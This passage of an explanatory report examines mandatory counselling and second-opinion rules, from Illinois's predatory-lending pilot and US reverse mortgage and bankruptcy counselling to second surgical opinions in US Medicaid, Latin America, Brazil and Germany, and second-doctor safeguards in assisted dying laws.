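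Borrowers with higher credit scores could avoid counselling by choosing a different loan, and often did. Those scoring 621 to 650 became 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to take the interest-only, unverified-income and early-adjusting loans that required counselling at their scores. Borrowers scoring above 650 could take the same loans without counselling and did not cut back on them, but they did cut back on loans with features that triggered counselling at any score, such as early-repayment penalties. *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2020), the final version of the study, estimates that risky loans fell by between 10 and 40 per cent among people who could avoid counselling.

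One agency's records show that borrowers abandoned about 19 per cent of 191 loan offers after counselling, and were more likely to do so if the counsellor had called the loan unaffordable or fraudulent. Borrowers who renegotiated an unaffordable loan often ended up with lower payments, but about half of the problem loans that went ahead were unchanged. Counsellors commonly recommended fixed rates, yet as many borrowers switched from fixed to adjustable rates as from adjustable to fixed.

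This agency may not have been typical. Its counsellors recorded "no issues" for at least 101 of the 191 offers (53 per cent), whereas Housing Action Illinois reports that 12 per cent of all reviews in the pilot ended that way. Either the agency saw unusually good loans or its counsellors were more lenient.

The counsellors' warnings were probably sound. Among 121 of these loans that Agarwal and colleagues could follow, those taken out despite a counsellor's warning defaulted 6.5 percentage points more often than the rest, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. For loans with signs of fraud, the gap was 12.3 points.

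Despite the warnings, borrowers did not reject loan offers any more often than before. They may have had little choice. Many sessions took place only a few days before the scheduled closing, when the advice was hardest to act on. Three-quarters of the counselled borrowers were refinancing, sometimes because they urgently needed cash for other debts. The rule also discouraged shopping around, because a borrower who found another lender needed another counselling session for the new offer.

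### Counselling as a cost and as an inspection

A counselling requirement can change behaviour even if people learn nothing from the counsellor. Suppose a borrower with a credit score of 700 has two loan offers. One would save her $200, but it requires counselling because it has an early-repayment penalty. If attending the session means losing half a day's work worth $250, she will take the other loan, just as she would if the first carried a $250 tax.

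Counselling can also work as an inspection, through what is known as the sentinel effect. A broker who has exaggerated a customer's income knows that the counsellor will ask for proof, and may drop the application before the session.

The pilot's credit-score thresholds let the economists test these explanations against each other, because each predicts that different people will give up risky loans.

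| Explanation | Who should give up risky loans | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors persuade borrowers | Borrowers scoring 620 or below, who all had to attend | No detectable change at the lenders that stayed |
| The official list of risky loans warns everyone | All borrowers in the area | Only some groups changed |
| People want to avoid the session | Borrowers scoring above 620, for the loans that would require them to attend | Mostly as predicted |

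This explanation does not fully fit the evidence, because borrowers with credit scores of 621 to 650 did not cut back on loans with early-repayment penalties and similar features, although these also required counselling. In the first test, counsellors had limited scope to change decisions, since borrowers with poor credit had the fewest alternatives. Advice given earlier, to people with more than one offer, might have changed more decisions.

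The design is much less useful for telling whether borrowers took loans that needed no counselling to save time or because their lenders steered them away from a review the lenders feared. Of the lenders that stayed, 89 per cent still offered interest-only or early-adjusting loans in the area, but they could have stopped recommending them.

Other evidence does point to inspection. Agarwal and colleagues found that in the six months before the rule took effect, the subprime lenders (those specialising in customers with poor credit) that stayed in the area raised their rejection rate from about 30 per cent of applications to about 50 per cent. Those that later left continued to reject just over 20 per cent. The lenders that stayed also made fewer loans based on unverified income to borrowers with credit scores of 620 or below. These borrowers had to see a counsellor whatever loan they took,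 so the drop cannot be explained by borrowers trying to avoid the session. But they had to bring proof of income, which made it risky for a lender to accept an invented figure. The $300 fee seems to have mattered less. If it had made lending unprofitable, lenders should have rejected more small loans, and they did not.

The threat of inspection apparently worked without much enforcement. The counselling agencies complained that, as far as they knew, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) had not investigated any of the suspected frauds they had recorded. Lenders could not have known that in advance, and might have become bolder if the pilot had run for its planned four years.

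### What the counsellors found, and the loans that disappeared

The agencies reviewed about 1,200 borrowers' loans in 20 weeks, and their findings suggest that the legislators were right to worry. More than half of the borrowers could not afford the loan or were close to that point. The state had declined to define "afford", so the agencies set their own limit for total debt payments at 45 per cent of income before tax. Even a looser limit of half of income would have been exceeded by 38 per cent of borrowers. About 9 per cent of the files showed signs of fraud.

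Nearly 90 per cent of the loans based on unverified income used an overstated figure. When one counsellor raised this with a broker, he or she replied that overstating income was the purpose of such a loan. Most borrowers with adjustable-rate loans were surprised to learn that the rate could change, because the broker had told them it was "fixed" without mentioning that this applied only for the first one to three years. Advice should be best at correcting misunderstandings like these, but most of the borrowers took similar loans even after being corrected.

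Mortgage lenders and estate agents objected that the rule was cutting off credit. Some residents' groups joined them, calling the rule discriminatory because 81 per cent of the people in the area were Hispanic or African American. One activist said that undocumented immigrants were afraid to buy homes because their legal status might go into the database. Opponents filed at least two lawsuits, and the governor suspended the pilot in January 2007.

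Lending data show that credit shrank in the area during the pilot, as the industry had said. Housing Action Illinois denied that there was conclusive evidence of this, pointing out that more than 300 licensed firms had arranged loans there during the pilot. But those firms, many of them brokers, could all have stayed in business while making far fewer loans, and the data show that this is roughly what happened.

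Losing these loans may have helped some borrowers and hurt others. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that about 32 per cent of the missing loans to low-score borrowers would have defaulted within 18 months, compared with 26 per cent of similar loans that lenders did make. If so, about two-thirds of the missing loans would not have defaulted in that time. Some of those borrowers would have struggled later or overpaid, and others would have kept a home they could afford. The economists did not try to calculate whether the pilot did more good than harm.

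### Illinois since 2008

Illinois started a revised programme in July 2008 across Cook County, which includes Chicago, and later extended it to three more counties. Loans now require counselling if they have features such as adjustable rates, early-repayment penalties or fees above 5 per cent. The larger area makes it harder for lenders to stop doing business there in protest.

Few borrowers who need the counselling now receive it. According to IDFPR's *Anti-Predatory Lending Database Semi-Annual Summary Report* (2024), 702 borrowers needed it between April and September 2024, and 11 got it. In the same six months, lenders changed 651 loans that would have required counselling so that they no longer did. They had changed 40,671 loans this way since 2008. By March 2026, 22,130 borrowers in total had required counselling and 7,343 had received it (IDFPR, 2026). Since September 2024, 1,937 more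 borrowers had needed counselling and 53 more had received it.

IDFPR takes the figures as a sign that the requirement deters lenders from offering predatory loans, and says it has no evidence that responsible lending has suffered. Deterrence is plausible, although the 2008 financial crisis also made many of these loans much rarer nationwide. If deterrence is the purpose, a fee or a ban on the same loan features might achieve it without counselling. But counselling lets a borrower with a good reason to want such a loan get one, if her lender is willing to wait for the session.

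### Reverse mortgages

Counselling is much harder to avoid with a reverse mortgage, because every borrower must have it. A reverse mortgage is a loan to an older homeowner, who makes no monthly repayments. The lender adds interest to the debt, and the loan falls due when the owner dies, sells or moves out. At 6 per cent a year, a debt of $100,000 grows to about $179,000 after ten years and $321,000 after twenty. The owner must also keep paying property taxes and insurance, and can lose the house if she stops.

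Most US reverse mortgages are Home Equity Conversion Mortgages, which are federally insured loans open to homeowners aged 62 or over. The Department of Housing and Urban Development runs the counselling system, and the borrower needs a certificate from an approved counsellor before the lender can process the loan. Federal law requires the counsellor to discuss alternatives to the loan, its financial consequences, and its possible effects on taxes, public benefits and heirs.

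Congress tightened the rules on independence in 2008. The counsellor may not have links to, or take money from, anyone involved in making, funding or servicing the loan. The ban also covers sellers of annuities, investments or long-term care insurance, who might encourage the owner to buy these products with the borrowed money. HUD also requires lenders to give customers a list of agencies instead of steering them to one.

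Counselling agencies rely on government grants and on fees from borrowers, who may be able to pay out of the loan itself. An agency that is paid only when the loan closes has a small financial stake in the loan going ahead, which is a weak form of contingent charging.

Independent counsellors did not always give thorough advice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent staff posing as borrowers to 15 counselling sessions and reported the results in 2009. The counsellors generally gave accurate and useful information, but none covered everything HUD required. Seven left out required information about alternatives, and some overstated the length of the session in HUD's records.

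The missing alternatives matter because a lender has little reason to mention them. An owner who needs $10,000 for a new roof might do better with a local repair grant or a smaller house. The records with false session lengths described better advice than clients had received, as did the paperwork from Mrs Coleman's few minutes at the law firm.

In a 2012 report to Congress, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for household lending, concluded that many borrowers still struggled to understand how their debt would rise and their share of the home's value would fall. It also said that counselling needed improvement. Nearly one borrower in ten was at risk of foreclosure because of unpaid taxes or insurance. Considerable confusion thus remained after a compulsory session with an independent counsellor. The sessions may still have helped, but there was no uncounselled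 group for comparison.

The government has since relied less on the borrower's understanding. In 2013 it limited how much most borrowers could draw in the first year, and since 2015 lenders have had to assess whether an applicant can keep paying taxes and insurance. Counselling remains compulsory, but an owner who misunderstands the advice is now less able to make the costliest mistakes.

### The briefing before bankruptcy

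In 2005 Congress introduced a similar requirement for people who already had too much debt. Almost anyone filing for personal bankruptcy in the United States must get a briefing from an approved non-profit credit counselling agency within the 180 days before filing. The briefing can be in a group, by telephone or online. The agency outlines the help available and goes through the person's budget. The court can dismiss a case filed without a certificate of the briefing, although there are exceptions for emergencies, serious disability and military service in a combat zone. After filing, the person also takes a course on managing money.

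Supporters hoped that some people would find they could avoid bankruptcy, for instance by agreeing a repayment plan with their creditors. The law bars agencies from paying counsellors a bonus that depends on what the client decides. But creditors have traditionally paid agencies a share of what clients repay through such plans, so the agency itself may gain if a client does not file.

The GAO reported in 2007 that the value of the bankruptcy counselling requirement was unclear. Anecdotal evidence suggested that by the time most clients reached the briefing, their finances were so bad that they had no realistic alternative to bankruptcy, so the requirement was mainly an administrative obstacle for them. Nobody was tracking what clients did afterwards, so the GAO could not say how many had chosen another course. It recommended that the government start collecting this information.

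Bankruptcy filings fell from about 2.1 million in 2005 to about 0.6 million in 2006, but the drop does not show what effect mandatory counselling had. Many people had rushed to file before the new law took effect, and the same law introduced an income test and other hurdles.

The briefing typically cost about $50, and agencies had to serve people who could not pay. The $50 fee was a small part of the cost of going bankrupt. The GAO found in 2008 that the average lawyer's fee for the simplest form of personal bankruptcy had risen from $712 to $1,078 after the reform. But nearly everyone had to pay for the briefing. If two people in every 100 found a better alternative, the fees would come to $2,500 for each person helped, or $500 if ten did.

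## Second opinions before surgery

In the 1970s, three decades before Illinois tried a similar check on mortgage lenders, some American health insurers began paying for certain operations only if the patient had first seen a second doctor. They wanted to spare patients unnecessary surgery and to save money. Insurers were losing interest by the early 1990s, but Germany is now preparing a very similar rule.

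### How a programme worked

In 1972 Dr Eugene McCarthy started the first national programme in New York, with a benefit fund run jointly by a union and employers. Two years later he reported that 18.7 per cent of second opinions did not support the first doctor's recommendation, and that the programme saved $2.63 for every dollar spent. This history comes from *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General.

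In 1976, Massachusetts and Michigan made second opinions compulsory for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, started a voluntary programme in 1978. Few patients used it, and the research firm Abt Associates concluded that only compulsory programmes could save money.

By 1990, 14 states had compulsory second-opinion programmes for Medicaid patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* describes how they worked. Oregon covered all non-emergency surgery on hospital inpatients. The other 13 states each listed specific operations, usually common and expensive ones. Washington listed two and Colorado 27. All 13 lists included hysterectomy, and 12 included the removal of tonsils or adenoids.

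If a surgeon recommended a listed operation, the patient had to see a second doctor, who judged whether the operation was necessary. In ten states Medicaid paid nothing for it if the patient skipped this step. Pennsylvania paid half, and the other three states paid the hospital but not the surgeon.

A patient who had obtained the second opinion could usually ignore it. Nine of the 14 states paid for the operation even if the second doctor advised against it. In the other five the second doctor had something close to a veto, since few people on Medicaid could afford to pay for surgery themselves.

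The states also differed on how independent the second doctor had to be. Eleven restricted business ties between the two doctors. Seven barred the second doctor from performing the operation, but six allowed it, which gave that doctor a financial reason to agree that the patient needed surgery. Missouri and Tennessee imposed no restrictions.

### Counting the operations that patients gave up

Abt Associates also evaluated the compulsory programme in Massachusetts and reported that it had cut the volume of surgery by 20 per cent and saved an estimated $1 million a year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. But by about 1990, around half of the Massachusetts Medicaid patients whose second doctor did not confirm the recommendation for surgery had the operation anyway.

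Such figures are hard to interpret, as an invented example shows. Suppose surgeons recommend surgery for 1,000 patients and second doctors do not confirm 200 of the recommendations, close to the rate McCarthy reported. Half of those 200 patients have the operation anyway, and 140 of the other 800 decide against it.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
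| Had the operation | 660 | 100 | 760 |
| Did not have it | 140 | 100 | 240 |

In this example, patients are far more likely to give up surgery if the second doctor opposes it. But second doctors usually agree with the first, so more patients give up an operation that both doctors recommended (140) than one that the second doctor opposed (100).

Neither number measures the effect of the advice, because there is no control group of similar patients who saw only one doctor. Even without a second opinion, some people never have the operation a surgeon recommends, because they start to feel better, lose their nerve or move away. Second doctors probably disagree most often about patients with mild symptoms, who are also the most likely to decide against surgery on their own, so some of the 100 might have gone without surgery anyway.

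The 140 cases are no easier to interpret. Although both doctors recommended surgery, the second may have told some patients about risks the first had not mentioned. Other patients may have had more time to think, or found the extra appointment too much trouble.

### The sentinel effect

Some of the fall in surgery may have come from the sentinel effect, in which a surgeon who knows that a colleague will examine the patient decides not to recommend a doubtful operation. Researchers cannot count the operations that surgeons considered but never proposed, so they had to infer the effect from the overall fall in surgery. In the example above, only 10 per cent of referred patients give up surgery after a non-confirmation. If surgery fell by 20 per cent, as in Massachusetts, half of the fall seems unexplained.

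But the sentinel effect is only one way to explain the rest. Suppose that without the programme, surgeons would have recommended the same 1,000 operations and 50 patients would have backed out, leaving 950 operations. The 760 operations performed with the programme would then be a 20 per cent reduction without any sentinel effect.

Suppose instead that without the programme surgeons would have recommended 1,100 operations and 150 patients would have backed out. That also gives 950 operations, so 760 is again 20 per cent lower. This time, nearly half of the difference comes from surgeons recommending fewer operations. Either pattern could have produced a 20 per cent fall like the one in Massachusetts.

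The HHS Office of Inspector General credited the sentinel effect with making compulsory programmes work, and thought voluntary ones lacked it because most patients never sought a second opinion. But this contrast does not establish that the sentinel effect was responsible, because a programme that hardly anyone uses would achieve little even if all the benefit came from the advice itself.

Better evidence comes from the non-confirmation rate, the share of second opinions that do not support surgery. This rate should fall if surgeons stop proposing weak cases. McCarthy reported a rate of 18.7 per cent in 1974, but by about 1990 the average across eight states was 4.9 per cent.

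The rate could also have fallen because second doctors became less willing to contradict their colleagues, or because surgical practice changed for other reasons. The programmes covered different patients and operations. Oregon's rate was only 0.59 per cent, but its programme included many routine operations that few doctors would have questioned.

Payment rules may also have affected non-confirmation rates. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the three states with the lowest rates all refused to pay for an operation that the second doctor had not confirmed, while the five with the highest rates all paid. Second doctors may hesitate to say no if that will stop the operation. The sentinel effect is another possible explanation, since surgeons in the stricter states had more to lose and may have proposed only strong cases. But expecting a review can make some advisers behave worse,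 so it would not necessarily have improved surgeons' behavior.

### Why the programmes declined

In 1983 the Inspector General urged the federal government to make second opinions compulsory in Medicaid and Medicare, and estimated that this would save $157 million a year. The agency running the two programmes refused. In 1986 it proposed a rule for Medicaid but never brought it into force. In 1992 the Inspector General supported withdrawing the proposed rule because the evidence had become "limited and inconclusive".

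Only three of the 14 states had evaluated their programmes recently. Colorado still found its programme worthwhile. Wisconsin's first evaluation, in 1981, found that its programme saved money, but the second, in 1985, found that it only broke even. Around 1990 the programme was still reducing surgery, but it saved more than it cost for only one of the two operations studied.

Michigan ended its programme in 1990 and gave the HHS Office of Inspector General several reasons.

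- Half of the patients whose second doctor did not confirm the recommendation had the operation anyway.
- When the state separately reviewed a sample of operations, it judged only about 3 per cent medically unnecessary.
- The state already reviewed hospital admissions, and expected that adding these operations to that review would cost less, cause less confusion and limit surgery just as well.
- Doctors had changed how they practised and were now used to having colleagues review their decisions.

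The first reason is less damning than it sounds, because if patients are free to decide, a programme does not fail each time someone has surgery knowing that two doctors disagree. The other half of these patients did not have the operation, but Michigan had no control group, so it could not know how many would have had it without the programme.

The non-confirmation rate does affect the cost, though. Michigan's rate of 10.6 per cent was the highest of the eight states that reported one, and about 53 non-confirmed patients gave up surgery there for every 1,000 second opinions. At the average rate of 4.9 per cent, about 25 would. If a second opinion cost $100, the state would spend about $4,000 for each of those 25 patients. At the 18.7 per cent rate that McCarthy reported in 1974, it would spend about $1,100 for each non-confirmed patient who gave up surgery.

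This calculation leaves out the sentinel effect, in which surgeons propose fewer doubtful operations because they know a second doctor will review them. That may have been the main benefit. A programme could prevent operations this way even if its second doctors confirmed every recommendation, and surgeons might go back to proposing doubtful operations if it ended. Michigan was relying on its other review to keep surgeons careful.

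By then, 34 states that did not require a second opinion used precertification or a similar check, in which a reviewer decides before treatment whether it is appropriate. Private insurers covering more than 47 million people had also stopped actively selling second-opinion programmes as a separate product. They told the Inspector General that the large early savings were no longer possible because second doctors usually confirmed the first recommendation. Under precertification, the surgeon still has to satisfy an outside reviewer, but the patient does not get advice from a second doctor.

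Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the research on second-opinion programmes and found at least one serious gap in every study. Some lacked a suitable control group, some did not fully measure costs and outcomes, and some were too small or too short. They concluded that the programmes' value was still an open question. Their criticism applies to the early favourable results as well as the later disappointing ones. The Inspector General maintained that there was clear evidence of savings in 1986, but that evidence was weaker than it looked because it lacked proper control groups.

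### A randomised trial of caesareans

Althabe, Belizan and colleagues later tested a second-opinion policy with a proper control group in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (2004). The policy required doctors who decided on a non-emergency caesarean to get a second opinion based on the best available evidence. The researchers paired 36 similar hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico and randomly chose one in each pair to adopt the policy. Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, with 149,276 deliveries between them.

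Randomising whole hospitals allowed the trial to capture any sentinel effect, in which doctors who expect some of their decisions to be reviewed become more careful with every patient. If the researchers had randomised individual women within each hospital, this effect could have reduced caesareans in both groups, and the comparison would not have shown the reduction.

The researchers had hoped to reduce the caesarean rate by 25 per cent, but it fell by 7.3 per cent relative to the control hospitals (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 14.5 per cent). The true effect could therefore be close to zero or twice the estimate, but it is almost certainly smaller than they had hoped. Most of the reduction was in caesareans during labour, which fell by 12.6 per cent. Mothers and babies did no worse under the policy, and women were just as satisfied with their care.

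Cochrane's *Non-clinical interventions for reducing unnecessary caesarean section*, a review of the evidence up to March 2018, concludes with high certainty that clinical guidelines combined with a mandatory second opinion slightly reduce caesareans. It puts the reduction at 1.9 percentage points, or 19 fewer caesareans per 1,000 deliveries. The relative fall was 7.3 per cent, which implies a starting rate of about 26 per cent. At that rate, the researchers had been hoping for about 65 fewer caesareans per 1,000 deliveries.

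The trial measured the effect of the whole policy, so it cannot show whether second doctors changed decisions or first doctors became more cautious. Cochrane reports a similar fall, of 1.8 points, where hospitals combined guidelines with audit and feedback, which means reviewing doctors' past decisions and telling them the results. That policy did not require a second doctor before each operation. The results come from different studies, but they suggest that much of the benefit may come from doctors knowing that someone will look at their decisions.

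The evidence for advising the women themselves was weaker. Some small studies of childbirth classes and relaxation training showed large reductions in caesareans, but Cochrane rated this evidence as low-certainty. It found with moderate certainty that computer-based decision aids made little or no difference.

### Back surgery in Brazil and the United States

Recent research on second opinions before surgery mostly concerns the spine. At the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo, patients whose surgeons have recommended back or neck surgery first see doctors who are not spine surgeons and have no financial interest in what they recommend. If these doctors favour surgery or cannot agree, the patient sees a randomly chosen team of spine surgeons, and a board of specialists discusses the case. Patients can reject the resulting recommendation.

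Antonioli, Malheiro and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of a second opinion program on spine surgeries*, followed 1,088 patients for two years. The programme recommended surgery for only 34.7 per cent of them, and mostly physiotherapy or exercise for the rest. The sharpest disagreement was over spinal fusion, a major operation that permanently joins vertebrae. The first doctors had recommended it for 737 patients, and the programme agreed for only 40 of them.

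After two years, 73.5 per cent of the patients reported a meaningful improvement in quality of life. Antonioli and colleagues estimate that only 65.8 per cent would have improved if they had followed the first recommendation, and that the programme saved about $6,700 per patient. To estimate what would have happened under the first recommendation, they used data from patients who had the same type of operation at the hospital after the programme had recommended surgery. But those patients had started with a worse quality of life, so they may be a poor guide to how the others would have fared.

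Patients in such programmes might merely postpone surgery. In São Paulo, only 31 of 600 patients treated without surgery had an operation within two years. But the study included only people who completed the follow-up, so it could have missed patients who left and had surgery elsewhere.

Two American insurers required patients to see a physiatrist, a doctor who specialises in rehabilitation, before they could see a spine surgeon. At one, surgery fell by 29 per cent, from 2.7 to 1.9 operations per 1,000 members. At the other, it had fallen by about 9 per cent by 2011 but was about 9 per cent above its starting level by 2013, perhaps because patients had only delayed their operations. The results may differ because the first insurer used specially approved centres while the second accepted any physiatrist, but neither study had a control group that could rule out other causes.

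*Second opinions for spinal surgery* (Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues, 2022) reviews 12 studies and describes both insurers. None of the studies was randomised, and the reviewers rated 11 as poor in quality. No study compared the health of people who received a second opinion with that of people who did not.

### Why disagreement does not show who is right

Supporters of second opinions often cite how often doctors disagree. In the studies that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed, the second opinion agreed that surgery was necessary in anywhere from 0 to 83 per cent of cases. The figure of 0 per cent comes from just 11 high-risk patients. The studies also defined agreement differently, which explains part of the remaining variation. One American surgeon agreed with 83 per cent of recommendations in a 2011 study, but with only 39 per cent in a 2013 study that also counted cases where the proposed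 operation was too extensive or used the wrong approach as disagreements.

Even a consistent measure of disagreement would not show which doctor was right. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients need surgery, and that two surgeons each judge patients correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently. The first surgeon recommends surgery to 500 people, of whom 400 need it. The second surgeon sees only those 500, and rejects 80 of the 100 unnecessary operations and 80 of the 400 necessary ones. The non-confirmation rate is 32 per cent, and half of the non-confirmations are mistakes, even though the surgeons are equally accurate.

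If every patient follows the second surgeon's advice, 340 people have surgery instead of 500. Unnecessary operations fall from 100 to 20, but 80 people who need an operation do not get one. The programme also does nothing for another 100 people who need surgery, because the first surgeon did not recommend it and so they never see the second. A check that covers only recommendations to operate can find unnecessary surgery but not missed surgery, so it will tend to reduce the number of operations whichever surgeon is more accurate.

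Whether that is a good trade depends on the operation. For spinal fusion, whose benefits over non-surgical treatment are often doubtful, avoiding 80 unnecessary operations might easily justify delaying 80 useful ones. The balance could be very different for a cancer operation.

Doctors can disagree for reasons unrelated to skill. A surgeon and a rehabilitation specialist may place different value on avoiding an operation, and a patient's pain may have eased by the second appointment. People who choose to seek a second opinion often already have doubts, sometimes for good reason, so disagreement will be more common in voluntary programmes than in programmes that cover everyone.

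Doctors can also agree too readily, so a second doctor's agreement does not prove that a recommendation is sound. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (2026) summarises interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, which found that second doctors avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. The same reluctance could affect the second doctor whom many assisted dying laws require.

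Checking both opinions against an outside standard is more informative. The same review reports a German study of 584 cancer patients in which, without a second opinion, at least 20 per cent would not have received advice that fully followed clinical guidelines. Guidelines can be wrong, but they provide a reason to prefer one opinion to another. To find out which doctor's advice leads to better health, researchers would need to take patients whose doctors disagree, randomly assign them to one recommendation or the other, and follow them for several years.

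### Germany's right to a second opinion

Since July 2015, publicly insured patients in Germany have had a legal right to an independent second opinion before certain planned operations. The right covers operations that doctors may be recommending too readily, according to the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA, 2017), which decides the details of public health coverage. It applied to thirteen procedures by November 2026, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Eingeschränkte Nasenatmung* (2026) reports that the committee plans to add surgery for blocked noses in July 2027.

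A programme in Bavaria provides some evidence on knee replacements, which the committee added to the list in 2020. *Effects of a medical second opinion programme on patients' decision* (Weigl, Pietzner and colleagues, 2021) reports on 141 people who had volunteered to see an experienced knee surgeon after another doctor recommended the operation. The second doctor recommended operating now on 40 per cent, operating later on another 40 per cent if the knee got worse, and not operating on the remaining 20 per cent.

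Of 111 patients who described how urgent the first recommendation had been, 51 said the first doctor had recommended surgery only if the knee got worse or at some later point. In many of these cases both doctors may have thought the operation could wait, so it would be misleading to say that the second doctor disagreed with 60 per cent of the recommendations. But among the 21 patients who already had a date for surgery, the second doctor recommended going ahead for only five.

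The second opinion mainly helped people who had not made up their minds. Before the appointment, 56 of the 137 patients who answered the question were undecided. Afterwards, half of them favoured surgery, a quarter opposed it and a quarter were still unsure. Only four of the 46 who had wanted surgery decided against it, and five of the 35 who had not wanted it came to favour it. The number who favoured surgery therefore rose from 46 to more than 70, although some may have been thinking of a later operation.

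Patients' average confidence in their decision also rose from 5.4 to 7.8 out of 10. Greater confidence does not mean the decision was right, and Weigl and colleagues did not track what patients eventually did. They found that the second doctor was more likely to recommend surgery when X-rays showed severe arthritis or the knee seriously reduced the patient's quality of life, as German guidelines advise. This is some evidence that the advice was good, although the second doctor knew what the first had recommended.

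Germany may soon make some of these second opinions compulsory. G-BA (2026) describes a government bill under which doctors and hospitals could not charge for selected operations unless the patient had obtained a second opinion. As in most of the American programmes, the patient could have the operation whatever the second doctor advised. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) would have to select at least one operation by 31 March 2027 and at least one more each year. At least 15 working days would have to pass between the first doctor's explanation and the operation.

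The wider reform passed the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, in July 2026, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *GKV-Reform passiert Bundesrat, Entlastung für Kliniken und Pharma versprochen* (2026). In October, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künftig braucht es zwei Ärzte für eine Diagnose* reported that from spring 2027 patients might need a second specialist's diagnosis before knee surgery, and that many practices were already full.

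The committee's impartial members had warned of such shortages in June. In 2024, Germany had only 551 approved providers of second opinions on knee replacements, and surgeons carried out 173,200 first-time knee replacements. If the rule had applied then, each provider would have had to see about 314 of these patients, or six a week, on top of their other work. A shortage would also make the results harder to interpret, since the number of operations could fall because patients were waiting for an appointment. But adding operations to the list one at a time would let researchers compare them with similar operations not yet on it, which would give Germany better evidence than most American states ever collected.

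## The second doctor in assisted dying laws

Many laws that allow assisted dying require a second doctor to examine the patient before the first may give or prescribe a lethal drug. The second doctor mainly checks legal conditions, such as whether the diagnosis is right, whether the patient has the mental capacity to decide and whether the request is voluntary. Unlike a surgeon giving a second opinion on a knee replacement, the second doctor does not have to say whether the patient should go ahead.

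Suppose a man with terminal cancer asks to die because he does not want his daughter to have to nurse him. The second doctor reads his records, sees him alone, and asks what he understands and whether anyone has pressured him. If she thinks his daughter would gladly nurse him, she may tell him so. But if he meets the conditions and still wants to die, she may not find him ineligible because she disagrees with his choice.

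### Who picks the second doctor, and what a refusal does

| Place | Who brings in the second doctor | Test of independence or suitability | If the second doctor says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The first doctor, preferably through a duty roster | No personal, organisational, hierarchical or financial tie to the first doctor; not the patient's relative, friend or treating doctor | The first doctor may go ahead with good reasons, or consult someone else |
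| Oregon | The attending physician | Qualified to diagnose the disease; no test of ties between the two doctors | The attending physician needs another doctor's confirmation, and the law sets no limit on asking |
| Canada | The practitioner providing the assisted death must ensure there is a second opinion | Neither practitioner supervises or mentors the other, knowingly gains from the death beyond a normal fee, or knows of another tie that would affect objectivity | The provider needs another practitioner's confirmation, and the Criminal Code sets no limit on asking |
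| Victoria, Australia (2017 Act) | The coordinating practitioner | Approved training and specialist or general-practice qualifications | The coordinating practitioner may refer the patient to another doctor |
| England and Wales (defeated bill) | The coordinating doctor | Not a relative, a colleague in the same practice or team, a doctor who has treated the terminal illness, or someone who expects to gain from the death | One further referral, if the patient asks for it |

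Oregon's Death with Dignity Act requires the consulting physician to confirm the diagnosis in writing and verify that the patient is capable, informed and acting voluntarily. The Act does not bar the attending physician from choosing a partner in the same practice as the consultant. If either doctor thinks that a psychiatric disorder may be impairing the patient's judgement, they must refer the patient for counselling, and nobody may prescribe the medication until the counsellor has ruled out such impairment.

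Canada's two assessors can be doctors or nurse practitioners. Two colleagues of equal rank in one clinic could pass the Criminal Code's independence test, because it depends largely on what they know or believe about their own objectivity. Victoria's Act put more weight on competence, requiring both practitioners to complete approved training before assessing anyone and at least one to have experience of the patient's disease. The coordinating practitioner then needed a government permit.

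### The Dutch consultant

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless it is performed by a doctor who meets six statutory conditions and reports the death. One condition is to consult an independent doctor, who must see the patient and give a written opinion on whether four of the others are met: the request is voluntary and well considered, the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, the patient is properly informed, and there is no reasonable alternative. Because the patient need not be dying, the consultant comes closer to judging the choice itself than a doctor who only confirms a prognosis.

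The consultant reports to the first doctor to help her decide. According to the *EuthanasieCode* (2026) of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, the five regional committees that review every reported death, the consultant does not give "permission". The first doctor must weigh the opinion heavily but can go ahead against it if she can justify doing so. She can also approach another consultant, but she should not keep looking until she finds one who agrees with her. If she consults several, she must hand over all their reports after the death.

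A doctor who goes ahead against a negative opinion still takes a serious risk. If a committee later decides that the doctor failed to meet a condition, it must tell the public prosecutor and the health inspectorate. A consultant who has no veto may therefore prevent many assisted deaths, because the first doctor will not want to defend the decision alone.

Nearly all consultants come from the SCEN programme (Support and Consultation on Euthanasia in the Netherlands). The doctors' federation KNMG trains them, and only doctors can call them in. The review committees prefer SCEN doctors to be assigned by duty roster, which gives the first doctor less opportunity to choose a sympathetic colleague.

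Their definition of independence rules out a consultant who is the first doctor's relative, practice partner or patient, or a trainee who depends on the first doctor. Two doctors who regularly act as consultant for each other may not be independent either. Knowing each other from a professional discussion group does not in itself compromise independence, but meeting socially may. SCEN doctors can also support a colleague who is unsure how to handle a request, but one who gives more than advice and information may no longer be independent enough to act as consultant in that case.

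The consultant should also see the patient alone, without even the first doctor in the room. Patients may find it hard to voice doubts in front of a doctor who has spent weeks arranging their death at their request.

### The bill for England and Wales

The UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, in the version the House of Commons passed in June 2025, would have added a panel review after the two doctors' assessments. It covered adults who could reasonably be expected to die within six months.

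1. The coordinating doctor, who had agreed to take the case, would assess the patient's prognosis, capacity and wishes, and check for coercion or pressure. If satisfied, that doctor would refer the patient to an independent doctor.
2. After a seven-day reflection period, the independent doctor would assess the same main conditions. Both doctors would have to examine the patient and discuss the available treatment and palliative care, which relieves symptoms without curing the disease.
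3. A panel consisting of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker would decide whether the patient was eligible. It would have to question or hear from at least one of the doctors and, save in exceptional circumstances, the patient.
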